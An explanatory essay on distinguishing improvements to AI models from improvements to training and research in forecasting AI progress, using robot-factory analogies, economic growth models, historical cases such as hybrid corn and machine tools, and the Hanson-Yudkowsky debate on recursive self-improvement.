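# Technology and meta-technology in AI forecasting: improving AI systems versus improving what produces them

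## What makes something a meta-technology

A meta-technology is a technology whose output is another technology. For example, a robot that packs boxes or welds car doors is a technology, and the factory that builds the robot is a meta-technology. A forecast of how many boxes robots will pack in ten years depends on whether engineers are improving the robots, the factory, or both.

Artificial intelligence has a similar chain. People use a model, which is a very large mathematical function, stored as a file of numbers, that turns a question into an answer or an instruction into code. Developers produce the model by training, in which computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the function does well on a huge collection of examples. Researchers, in turn, look for better ways to train models. The phrase "AI progress" doesn't distinguish between models, training and research, which is a problem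 for anyone who wants to predict how fast that progress will be.

Here, "product" means the thing that does the final work, such as a robot or an AI model in use. The production process is everything that turns inputs into a product. For AI, this means the data, code, chips and methods that go into training a model. A technology is a meta-technology relative to the product it helps produce. A robot factory is a meta-technology for robots, as is the training process for AI models, together with the research that improves it.

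### Five changes that look alike

Suppose the robots in a country pack twice as many boxes this year as last year. At least five different changes could have caused the increase, and each has a counterpart in AI.

| Robots | AI |
|---|---|
| A better robot | A better model |
| More robots from more factories | More running copies of a model |
| A better factory | A better training process |
| A better way of designing factories | Better research methods |
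| Robots that work in the factory | Models that do AI research |

A better packing robot packs faster or drops fewer boxes, but it doesn't help the factory that made it produce more robots or build the next design. Similarly, a better model writes more reliable code for its users, but it doesn't make its successor easier to build unless someone uses it for AI research.

A firm can produce more robots without anyone learning anything by building a second factory from the blueprints of the first. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, which sets definitions for surveys of business innovation, does not count the purchase of identical models of equipment a firm already has as innovation. The OECD glossary calls such purchases "capital-widening", meaning that the firm has more capital of the same sort.

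Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how fast automated industry could grow, points out that a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, while even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. Running another copy of a model takes only chips and electricity, so the AI equivalent of a second factory is a second data centre. Repeating the same training run would give the developer another model much like the first, which would be of little use.

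A better factory makes more robots, or better ones, from the same steel, labour and floor space. A better training process reaches a given capability with less computation. The usual measure of this gain is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation required for a given capability. Developers can use the gain to match last year's model for less money or to train a better model on last year's budget. If they train a better model, the public sees an improved product, although the improvement came from the production process.

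Changing how engineers design factories is a step further back than improving a factory. If engineers learn to simulate an assembly line before building it, existing factories don't change, but the next improvements should come sooner. In 2018, the OECD added a category for this work to its manual, "product and business process development". Its examples include rapid prototyping, high-throughput screening and the use of gene editing to develop new plant varieties. The manual cautions that such work may not lead to any innovation, and the same is true in AI. A cheap small-scale test that reliably predicted which changes to a training method would work at full scale would be a better research method, but its value would depend on what researchers found with it.

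When the owner of a robot factory moves some of the finished robots from the warehouse to the assembly line, the product becomes an input to its own production, even if neither the robots nor the factory has improved. In AI, this happens when a model writes training code, runs experiments or suggests what to try next. The robots are only an illustration. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on AI and manufacturing, warns that "machines making more machines doesn't mean hordes of robots building more robots" and treats the picture of humanoids simply replacing factory workers as a cartoon. An automated plant without humanoids can still make parts for the next automated plant.

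These changes often arrive together. The OECD says its types of innovation are not mutually exclusive, since a new process can also raise the quality of a product. In AI, greater scale can improve the product too. A robot maker who builds ten times as much factory capacity gets roughly ten times as many robots of the same quality, whereas an AI developer who puts ten times as many chips into a single training run can get a better model using the same methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accordingly models AI capabilities as depending on both training computation and algorithmic efficiency. A better model is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that anyone has become better at making models.

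### The same object in two roles

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. The same lathe is a product to the firm that builds it and part of the production process to the firm that buys it to make axles.

Firms that made machine tools have fallen on both sides of this line. Brown & Sharpe, an American manufacturer, began building machine tools for its own workshops, found that other manufacturers wanted them, and ended up with machine tools as its main business. Ford also made important advances in machine tools for its own plants, but it never became a seller of them, and they stayed part of its process for making cars. The OECD definitions allow for both cases. A product can be an input to the production of other goods, and a business process is like a service for which the firm is its own customer.

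An AI model that writes code can also be both a product and part of the process that produces AI models. For example, a bank pays for access to a model and uses it to write payments software, while the laboratory that trained the model uses it to write the code that will train its successor.

Whether a model counts as a meta-technology depends on which technology is being forecast. In a forecast of AI progress, a laboratory's use of the model to develop AI systems counts as production, while a bank's use of it to write payments software counts as final work. In a forecast of progress in banking software, the model would be a meta-technology at the bank because it helps produce that software.

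This flexibility makes the label easy to earn. Even hammers qualify, since people use hammers to make hammers. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same difficulty about "recursive self-improvement", a common phrase for AI that improves AI. They note that some writers define it as a technology contributing to its own improvement, which could describe almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Crawford's account of history in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* supports their point. He attributes the long acceleration of economic growth to growth improving its own mechanisms, sometimes through a small step such as a new type of machine tool and sometimes through one as large as electric power. If such feedback is this common, a forecaster learns very little from the fact that AI contributes to AI research, and needs to know how much it contributes and how strongly research results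 respond to that contribution.

### A term without an owner

"Meta-technology" has no agreed meaning across fields. The sense used here is close to one in economics. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), a study of AI indicators and their use in governance, reports that some economists model AI as a "general purpose meta-technology" that could transform discovery and invention, and compares it in this respect to the patent. A patent is a legal right, not a machine, so the comparison suits a term that describes a role.

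Other uses of the term have little to do with producing technology. *Metafrontier frameworks for the study of firm-level efficiencies and technology ratios* (O'Donnell, Rao and Battese, 2008) defines the "metatechnology set" as every feasible combination of inputs and outputs, and uses it to compare firms that work under different conditions, such as farms on different continents. If a farm produces 60 per cent of what the full set allows from its inputs, and 80 per cent of what conditions in its own region allow, then the region's best practice reaches 75 per cent of what the full set allows. Scholars of information policy have used the word for digital and biological technologies with an unlimited range of possible inputs and outputs, unlike the narrower machinery of the industrial era.

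Some better-established terms partly overlap with "meta-technology". The distinction between process and product innovation separates changes in how a firm operates from changes in what it offers its customers. The distinction between capital goods and consumer goods separates durable things that people use for further production from things that households buy for their own use. It is broader than the distinction between meta-technology and technology, since capital goods include delivery vans, which don't build anything. The invention of a method of invention, an idea associated with the economist Zvi Griliches, is a discovery that makes many later discoveries easier, so it is most like a better way of designing factories.

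### Stocks, flows and loops

Arguments about the two levels use a few terms from economics. A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, and a flow is an amount added over a period. If a country has 1,000 robots and its factory adds 100 a year, the stock is 1,000 and the flow is 100 a year. The growth rate is the flow divided by the stock, here 10 per cent a year.

The growth rate can fall while the flow stays constant. Suppose the factory keeps adding 100 robots a year and none wear out. After ten years the stock is 2,000 and the growth rate has fallen to 5 per cent. To hold growth at 10 per cent, the factory would have to build more robots each year than the year before. In AI, the stock might be the current level of algorithmic efficiency, and the flow might be this year's improvement.

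Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at a steady growth rate. For slow growth, dividing 70 by the percentage rate approximates it well. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* uses a simple model in which a population of inventors grows at 1.4 per cent a year and so doubles every 50 years. AI has moved much faster by one measure of algorithmic progress, from Cunningham and colleagues. The training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings, so efficiency on this measure doubled about every nine months.

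Different parts of a chain can have different doubling times. In Forethought's rough figures, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, the computation a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If the elasticity of robot production with respect to factory workers is 0.5, then 1 per cent more workers yield about 0.5 per cent more robots. If that elasticity stays constant, the factory owner must quadruple the workforce to double production. Holding the other inputs fixed matters here, because it means the extra workers get no extra machines. In AI, the same calculation might apply to extra researchers who get no extra chips to test their ideas on.

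A feedback loop exists when a system's output becomes an input to its later production. In a second version of Clancy's model, for example, robots take over the inventing. The number of human inventors depends on people's choices about having children, but an economy manufactures robots, so inventions that make the economy more productive can also pay for more inventors.

Economists express the strength of a feedback loop using elasticities. In the loop that Cunningham and colleagues treat as central to AI, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it. As a hypothetical example, if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raised capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raised the flow of new algorithmic improvements by 0.6 per cent, the original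 gain would raise that flow by 0.3 per cent (0.5 × 0.6). If either elasticity were close to zero, the loop would still exist but would have little effect.

### Which change does the news report?

Announcements about AI rarely make clear which of these kinds of improvement they describe. If a laboratory releases a model that scores much higher on a programming test, the model is better, but the laboratory may have found a better training process or run the old one on more chips. The owner of a new data centre may use it to run more copies of a model, carry out a larger training run or do more research experiments. A claim that models now write most of a laboratory's code is about the use of models in AI development, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes, because writing code is only one of the jobs involved.

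The public also sees far more of the product than of the process. Anyone with an account can test a model, while training methods are usually trade secrets. The OECD found the same imbalance in ordinary business, where firms struggle to judge whether their own process innovations are new because other firms keep theirs confidential. Cunningham and colleagues list three aspects of production among the largest unknowns about AI: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided among people, data and computation, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. News about AI is mostly about models. Before extending a trend from it, a forecaster should ask which of the five changes it reports: a better model, more copies, better training, better research methods, or models doing the research.

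## How improving the producer changes growth

The country in the earlier example has 1,000 robots that never wear out and a factory that adds 100 a year. The robots work on farms, and people run the factory. Engineers then release a software update that immediately lets every robot, old or new, do 20 per cent more farm work. Ten years later, the country has 2,000 robots doing the work that 2,400 would have done without the update, so the gain is still 20 per cent. This is a level effect, a one-time rise in output that leaves the later growth rate unchanged. A rate effect is a lasting change in how fast output grows.

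If the engineers instead improve the factory so that the same workers make 120 robots a year, the stock of robots at first grows by 12 per cent a year rather than 10. But the factory's output is still constant, so growth still falls, to about 5.5 per cent after a decade, compared with 5 per cent without the improvement. The better factory eventually gives the country almost 20 per cent more robots than the original would have, but never more than that, so this is also a level effect, though a slower one. The robots always do less work in total than they would with the software update, and the difference stays equal to the work of 200 robots. Improving the producer doesn't change long-run growth if the product plays no part in production.

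### Robots on the assembly line

The result is different if robots do all the building. In this example, a new robot takes 2 robot-years of work, the amount two robots do in a year. This includes building the new robot's share of the factory, since a growing robot workforce would otherwise run out of places to work. The figure is an illustration, not an estimate of what real robots could do.

Each robot now builds half a robot a year. New robots start building as soon as they leave the line, so the stock compounds continuously, like interest:

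N(t) = 1,000 × e^(0.5t)

The growth rate is 50 per cent a year, so the stock of robots doubles every 1.39 years (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate). If a new robot took only 1 robot-year to build, the growth rate would be 100 per cent and the stock would double every 0.69 years.

If engineers make each robot 20 per cent better at building, a new robot takes 1.67 robot-years instead of 2. Growth rises to 60 per cent a year and the doubling time falls to 1.16 years. This single improvement makes growth faster from then on.

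To compare this with better farming, suppose the owner keeps every robot building for ten years and then sends them all to the fields. Without any improvement, there would be about 148,000 robots. If they were 20 per cent better at farming, they would do the work of 178,000. If they had instead been 20 per cent better at building, there would be about 403,000 of them. The gain from better building exceeds the gain from better farming after less than two years. A stronger gripper might help a robot both pick tomatoes and fit motors. It would have a level effect in the field and a rate effect in the factory.

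*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models in which machines can do people's work. In the simplest model, A stands for "how many machines a machine can build per year". If A stays fixed, as it does at 0.5 in the robot example, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If A keeps rising, the growth rate rises too, and the robots might double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

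The rate effect depends on robots being able to make more of everything needed to build robots. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which something essential, such as land, is in fixed supply. Without further technical progress, growth eventually stops even if machines do all the work, so a one-time improvement again has only a level effect. With steady technical progress, long-run growth equals the rate of progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that can't accumulate. Labour and land together receive about 67 per cent of income today, so technical progress of 1 per cent a year would give growth of about 1.5 per cent. If machines replaced labour, leaving only land with a 5 per cent share, the same progress would give growth of 20 per cent. Growth can therefore far exceed anything in the historical record even when a fixed input prevents it from accelerating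 forever.

### Factory or farm

If all of a country's robots build more robots, none are left to grow food, so someone has to decide how many new robots go to the factory and how many to the farm. Soviet planners faced a similar choice in the 1920s, when they could use new machines to make more machines or to make goods like cloth and bread. Grigory Feldman, a Soviet engineering economist, published a model of this choice in 1928. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis later developed the same model independently, and it became a rough guide for India's long-term planning.

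In *Shiftable versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, Weitzman (1971) sets out the model's assumptions. The country has little foreign trade, so it must make its own machines. It has more workers than jobs, so only a shortage of machines limits output. A new machine can go to either sector, but it can't be moved afterwards.

In robot terms, let M be the number of robots in the factory and b the number of new robots each of them builds in a year. The factory's yearly output of new robots, I, is the country's investment:

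I = b × M

A share s of the new robots joins the factory, so M grows by s × I a year. Since each extra factory robot adds b to yearly output, I grows by b × s × I a year. Investment therefore grows exponentially at the rate s × b:

I(t) = I₀ × e^(sbt)

The remaining share, 1 − s, goes to the farm. Adding up these yearly arrivals gives the number of farm robots, F, and farm output, which is what people consume, is proportional to it:

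F(t) = F₀ + (1 − s)/(sb) × I₀ × (e^(sbt) − 1)

Suppose b is 0.3 and the factory starts with 100 robots, so investment starts at 30 robots a year whatever the planners choose. If they send a third of new robots to the factory, investment grows at 10 per cent a year. If they send two thirds, it grows at 20 per cent, but at first the farm gets only half as many new robots.

| Years | Robots added to the farm, s = 1/3 | Robots added to the farm, s = 2/3 |
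|---|---|---|
| 5 | 130 | 86 |
| 10 | 344 | 319 |
| 11 | 401 | 401 |
| 15 | 696 | 954 |
| 20 | 1,278 | 2,680 |

The exact crossing point comes from setting the two farm totals equal. With x standing for e^(0.1t), the condition is:

200(x − 1) = 50(x² − 1)

Dividing both sides by 50(x − 1) leaves 4 = x + 1, so x is 3 and t is 10 × ln 3, or just under 11 years. Until then, people consume less under the plan that favours the factory. Their total consumption since the start takes almost 15 years to catch up.

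The growth rate, s × b, depends on how good robots are at building and on what share of them build. If farm robots became 20 per cent better, consumption would be 20 per cent higher at every date, but its growth rate would stay the same. The same improvement in factory robots would raise growth under the faster plan from 20 to 24 per cent a year.

In Weitzman's analysis, giving priority to machines that make machines is worthwhile only if b is greater than the rate at which society discounts the future. If it is, and the country starts with too few of these machines, the best plan is to put all new investment into making more of them. Consumption stays constant until the two sectors reach the right proportions, and then both sectors grow together.

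Weitzman mainly criticizes the model for exaggerating how hard it is to move machines between sectors. A machine tool can't bake bread, but a railway can carry flour as easily as building materials, and a power station can supply either sector. A general-purpose robot would be even easier to move, since it could leave the assembly line to help with the harvest. Early investment in the factory would then be less of a sacrifice. The model also assumes surplus labour, which is temporary. Once every worker has a job, nobody is left to run new machines, so b falls unless the machines can run themselves.

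### When improvements get harder to find

In the examples so far, each 20 per cent improvement took no effort. In practice, engineers have to find each one, and the next may be harder to find.

In an influential group of growth models from around 1990, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. If a country doubles its researchers and keeps them, technology grows twice as fast forever, so extra research has a rate effect. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that this prediction doesn't fit the history of industrial economies, and proposed a change to the model. In a simple form, it is:

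g = αS / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the equation reduces to the older models. If β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, so growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays fixed.

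For growth to stay constant, S must grow as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, then n = β × g, and steady growth is:

g = n / β

The number of researchers at any moment doesn't appear in this formula, only how fast that number is growing.

Suppose β is 1 and the number of robot engineers grows by 2 per cent a year, so robot technology also improves by 2 per cent a year. If the government doubles the number of engineers overnight, and the number then keeps growing by 2 per cent a year, progress jumps to 4 per cent a year. Progress then slows, because technology advances faster than it would have and new ideas become harder to find sooner. After about 35 years, technology is 1.5 times as advanced as it would have been, and progress has slowed to 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7 per cent a year. Eventually progress returns to 2 per cent a year, but technology remains twice as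 advanced as it would otherwise have been. In general, multiplying research effort by m eventually multiplies the level of technology by m^(1/β).

Jones (1998) describes the same division for population in *Growth*, a review of such models. A larger population generally raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income, depending on the model.

A level effect that takes decades to arrive is easy to mistake for a rate effect, especially if another follows before it has faded. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones argues that rising education and research intensity have kept the United States far from its long-run steady state, even though its growth has been stable. Neither can rise forever; the share of people working in research, for example, can't exceed 100%. A forecaster who extended the stable growth of the twentieth century would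 be assuming that something else will replace them as a source of growth.

### The evidence from chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of people working to improve it, and called the result research productivity. They estimated the number of people by dividing research and development spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. If the older growth models were right, research productivity would be constant.

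"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell in almost every area studied. In the US economy, research effort rose by a factor of 23 after the 1930s while productivity growth held steady or declined. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

The table gives Bloom and colleagues' main estimates. Its last column, calculated as m^(1/β), shows how much further a technology would eventually get if research effort doubled once. They give no β for medicine, where progress doesn't follow a steady percentage rate.

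| What improved | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | β | Eventual gain from doubling research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 | × 1.23 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | × 32 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 | × 1.10 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 | × 1.12 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 | × 1.11 |
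| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 | × 1.32 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – | – |
| Sales of listed US firms | Three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 | × 1.88 |

Chips have by far the lowest β, even though research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, because β compares the fall in research productivity with the progress made. The number of transistors per chip grew by 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, which gives a β of 0.2 (7 divided by 35). Chip research became less productive so quickly because the industry advanced so far, with more than 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s by the end of the period. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) repeat this figure in the published version of the paper.

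The last column shows that level effects can differ greatly in size. On these estimates, a single doubling of research effort would eventually raise corn yields by about a tenth, but it would multiply the number of transistors on a chip by 32. The chip figure is an extrapolation from a simple formula, but an improvement isn't necessarily minor just because its effect on growth is temporary.

The estimates depend on what counts as research. The crop figures in the table cover only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues added research on pesticides and other crop protection, the yearly decline in research productivity shrank to 6.2 per cent for corn, and research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 per cent a year. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas can get easier to find for a while.

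Research productivity for chips fell by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on how the whole industry's spending is counted, and by a factor of 347 when only Intel's is counted. One objection, raised on the blog Nintil, is that some companies may simply have got worse at research, with Intel driving the result. The Intel figure is weak evidence for that, because Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, and any company that grows from so small a start into a giant will show an enormous rise in spending. But the objection has some force, because research productivity can fall without ideas becoming harder to find. Management could get worse, or established firms could spend more to defend their market position, a possibility that Bloom and colleagues raise themselves.

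A rival explanation is that extra researchers don't help much. Bloom and colleagues assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, but researchers may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next. Trammell and Korinek point out that the data are consistent with either a world where ideas get much harder to find or one where research is very hard to do in parallel. In the extreme version of the second, a fixed team could sustain steady growth forever, but no number of extra researchers could push growth above a ceiling. The two explanations imply different outcomes if research effort stops growing, but under both, a large one-time increase in research effort does not permanently raise growth in proportion.

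### Slowing, exponential and accelerating growth

Robots and research can both be modelled as a stock and a flow that adds to it. The stock is the number of robots in one case and the level of technology in the other. Growth depends on the elasticity of the flow with respect to the stock, with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed.

If the elasticity is less than 1, the flow falls behind the stock and growth slows. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is more than 1, growth accelerates. The table shows how long successive doublings take if growth starts at 10 per cent a year and the elasticity stays constant.

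| Elasticity | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |

The factory run by people has an elasticity of 0, because it makes 100 robots a year however many robots already exist. Robots that build robots have an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, the stock would double faster and faster and become infinite after 20 years. No real stock can do that, so the elasticity would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same three regimes to AI and warn that acceleration at one time doesn't imply acceleration forever.

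In the Jones model, the elasticity is 1 − β when the number of researchers is fixed. It is about 0.8 for chips and far lower for the economy as a whole, so growth slows in both. But if robots did the research, as in the second version of Clancy's model, better technology would make it possible to fund more researchers. In the simplest case, where their number rises in proportion to technology, the elasticity increases to 2 − β, and growth accelerates if β is less than 1.

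The chip industry would easily pass this test, but the economy as a whole would not. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion, although they note that the chip estimate assumes the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. Even though the economy would fail the test, the feedback from automating research alone would raise its long-run growth from a third of the rate of population growth to a half, using their rounded estimate.

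Sceptics of explosive growth emphasise how thin the boundary between the regimes is. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes exponential growth from accumulating machines as a "knife-edge" case, because growth eventually falls if returns are slightly below the critical value, and output heads towards infinity if they are slightly above it. The essay also expresses doubt that estimates from today's economy would hold far outside the range of past experience.

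The doubt about extrapolation is hard to answer, but the knife-edge requirement that the elasticity be exactly 1 matters less over the period of a typical forecast. If the number of robots was growing by 50 per cent a year and the elasticity was 0.95 instead of 1, the number would still be growing by about 35 per cent a year after a thousandfold increase. An elasticity slightly below 1 means that exponential growth can't continue forever, but it still allows a very large expansion first.

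A steady exponential trend doesn't show that a technology is in the exponential regime. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014, a roughly three-million-fold increase, but chipmakers needed ever more researchers to keep up that pace. The Jones formula with a β of 0.2 implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, growth would have slowed to about 9 per cent a year by 2014, and chips would have had about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971.

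## Whether past inventions that improved invention sped up growth

Chipmakers kept improving chips at a steady pace by adding researchers. Occasionally, though, researchers find a better way to do research. In the Jones formula, a better method raises the constant α. This has the same effect as adding researchers, so it should speed up growth only for a time. Growth would stay faster only if better methods kept arriving or the technology started doing the research itself.

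### Hybrid corn

Before the 1930s, nearly all American farmers planted open-pollinated corn, whose plants fertilize one another. Breeders of hybrid corn make plants fertilize themselves for at least four years and keep only the best of each generation. The resulting inbred lines are feeble, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and some crosses do much better than open-pollinated corn. George Shull suggested the method in 1908. It was too expensive at first because the seed had to grow on a feeble inbred parent. In 1918 Donald Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, solved this by crossing two hybrids, so that the seed grew on vigorous plants.

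Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, called this "an invention of a method of inventing", because no single hybrid suited the whole country. Breeders had to apply the method again in each region. He studied the results in 31 states and 132 smaller districts by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land that farmers planted with hybrids:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling it approaches, b is the speed of the change, and a sets when it happens. The share rises slowly at first, fastest when it is halfway to the ceiling, and then slowly again. In Iowa it rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940.

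Other places waited much longer. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains the delay mostly by profit. Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn, so the business began in the Midwest, even though the double cross came from Connecticut. Some districts of Alabama and Georgia didn't have hybrids on even a tenth of their corn land until after 1948. Farmers also switched faster where hybrids added more bushels per acre. The percentage gain varied little, with hybrids yielding about 15 to 20 per cent more than the older varieties.

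If hybrids yielded 15 to 20 per cent more on the same land, Iowa's move from 6 to 90 per cent hybrids raised its average yield by roughly 12 to 17 per cent, or 2.4 to 3.1 per cent a year for five years. After that, nearly all the land was planted with hybrids, so the switch itself could add little more. It produced a one-time increase in yields rather than a lasting increase in their growth rate. Because regions switched at different times, the national gain was spread over more years than the gain in any one district.

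Further growth had to come from better hybrids. Breeders could use the method again, and experiment stations soon released new hybrids almost every year. But Bloom and colleagues found that breeders needed more and more research to keep yields rising. A better hybrid may give breeders better material to cross, but people still have to do the breeding.

### Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars

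Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, can improve production in many trades at once. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) traces how techniques moved between American trades. Until about 1840, machine makers typically built many kinds of machine for a small local market. Railways then made machinery cheaper to ship, and firms could specialize.

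Drop forging, which shapes hot metal between dies, advanced most at the Colt gun factory, and sewing-machine makers had adopted it by 1856. In 1878 Albert Pope produced his first Columbia bicycle in a corner of a sewing-machine plant in Hartford. Toolmakers later developed new turret lathes to make bicycle wheel hubs, and locomotive builders used these lathes for crankpins. After 1900, car makers became the machine-tool industry's largest customers, buying 25 to 30 per cent of its output.

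Skilled workers also carried techniques between industries. Albert Eames worked in firearms before becoming foreman of a sewing-machine foundry, where he introduced a moulding press that later spread to the hardware trade.

Rosenberg called this pattern technological convergence. Hintz explains on the National Museum of American History's blog that trades with very different products can face similar mechanical problems. A worker who could forge and mill a revolver's trigger could do much the same for a sewing machine's bobbin. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies the idea to computing, whose improvements also reach many other industries.

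Convergence could contribute a lot to growth without any feedback loop. Suppose a new milling machine cuts gun makers' costs by a tenth. Gun makers gain only once, but sewing-machine makers might get a similar gain ten years later, and bicycle makers ten years after that. A long enough series of these gains could sustain a whole economy's growth for decades, although each one raises growth only temporarily.

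The size of the effect is hard to check. McDougall (1966) writes in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910* that a study of machine tool output in this period faces a data problem "of formidable proportions". Rosenberg's examples are good evidence that techniques spread between trades, but they don't show how much faster the economy grew as a result.

### Deep learning as a research tool

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern argue in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018) that part of AI is also a method of invention. They divide the field into robotics, symbolic systems and deep learning. Symbolic systems reason with explicit symbols and rules, while deep learning trains many-layered networks on large numbers of examples to make predictions. They expect robots mainly to replace labour in making goods and services, but think deep learning could change research itself wherever researchers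 need to classify or predict things.

The 2018 paper's main example is Atomwise, a company that trained neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. Good enough predictions would save chemists from testing many useless candidates. As of the paper's publication, no drug found this way had reached the market.

Cockburn and colleagues collected scientific papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and sorted them into the three branches. They found that papers on learning systems shifted rapidly towards applications after 2009. The timing fits the surprisingly strong results that many-layered networks began to achieve in tasks such as computer vision. Researchers in the United States had been less committed to the approach than those elsewhere, and spent the following years catching up.

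A count of papers can show that a research tool is spreading, as Griliches's curves did for hybrid seed, but not how much more researchers discover with it. Cockburn and colleagues call their results preliminary and note that papers and patents capture only some of the research. They also warn that firms may keep valuable datasets to themselves, so that the tool helps fewer researchers than it could.

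Their comparison with lenses suggests how a new method might do more than save effort. Lenses made useful spectacles, but they also made microscopes and telescopes possible, which let scientists study things nobody had been able to see. A tool like that can open a field where the easy discoveries have not yet been made. This would postpone the point at which ideas get harder to find, though the new field would presumably run short of easy discoveries too.

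### The protected level

Hybrid corn, machine tools and deep learning all changed how people invent, but people still did the inventing. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2008 blog posts about whether growth would look different without that limit. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

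Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected rapid change. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in economic growth and predicted that machine intelligence would shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky thought that even this might be far too slow for an AI that could redesign itself, because nothing comparable had existed before.

Yudkowsky's argument begins with optimization processes, meaning anything that reliably finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection and human intelligence are two examples. He calls the designs the object level and the process that finds them the meta level, so a cat belongs to the object level and natural selection to the meta level.

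Yudkowsky calls a process that its products don't change a "protected" level. Natural selection is one example, since a better cat doesn't change how it works. The human brain is another, since a scientist's discovery may help other scientists make more, but they all still have the same kind of brain. On his account, progress has accelerated because each discovery leads to others, while the process that makes the discoveries has run at a roughly constant power.

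In rare cases, a product has changed the process that produced it. Sexual reproduction, a product of natural selection, changed how selection worked by combining two parents' genes into new mixtures for it to act on. Writing and science changed how people think without changing the brain itself. Yudkowsky argues that these few changes were powerful enough to divide the history of life, and later of humanity, into epochs.

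An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no protected level, meaning no part of the design that its improvements couldn't reach. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that such a machine could build still better machines, and Yudkowsky later argued that history might be a poor guide to what would follow. Past growth curves show a fixed process making better and better products, and anyone who extends them assumes that the process will stay fixed.

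He said this would not apply to a weak AI, which would achieve nothing with access to its own code, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. He also accepted that smaller changes would have smaller effects. He could well believe the economy would double about every seven years if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ.

### Hanson's test

Hanson turned this argument into a ranking of changes by how much they should speed up growth.

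| Kind of change | Examples | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| A new optimization process | Natural selection, human brains with culture, full AI | Largest |
| A change in how an existing process works | Cells, sex, writing, science | Much smaller |
| A discovery that opens the way to others | Farming, as Yudkowsky saw it | Smaller still |

Hanson first compared the ranking with the major events in the fossil record. One list had five: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), bacteria-like cells that grow in threads (3.5 billion), single cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction in those cells (1.1 billion), and animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of these, presumably cells and sex, belong in the second rank, and none belongs in the first. The arrival of human culture, which should be among the largest changes, is far less noticeable in the record. Hanson acknowledged that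 fossils are too patchy for a close match and concluded only that they don't strongly support the ranking.

More recent history allows a clearer test. Hanson counts three great accelerations in growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He estimates that all three raised growth by similar amounts, whereas the ranking implies that the first raised it by far the most.

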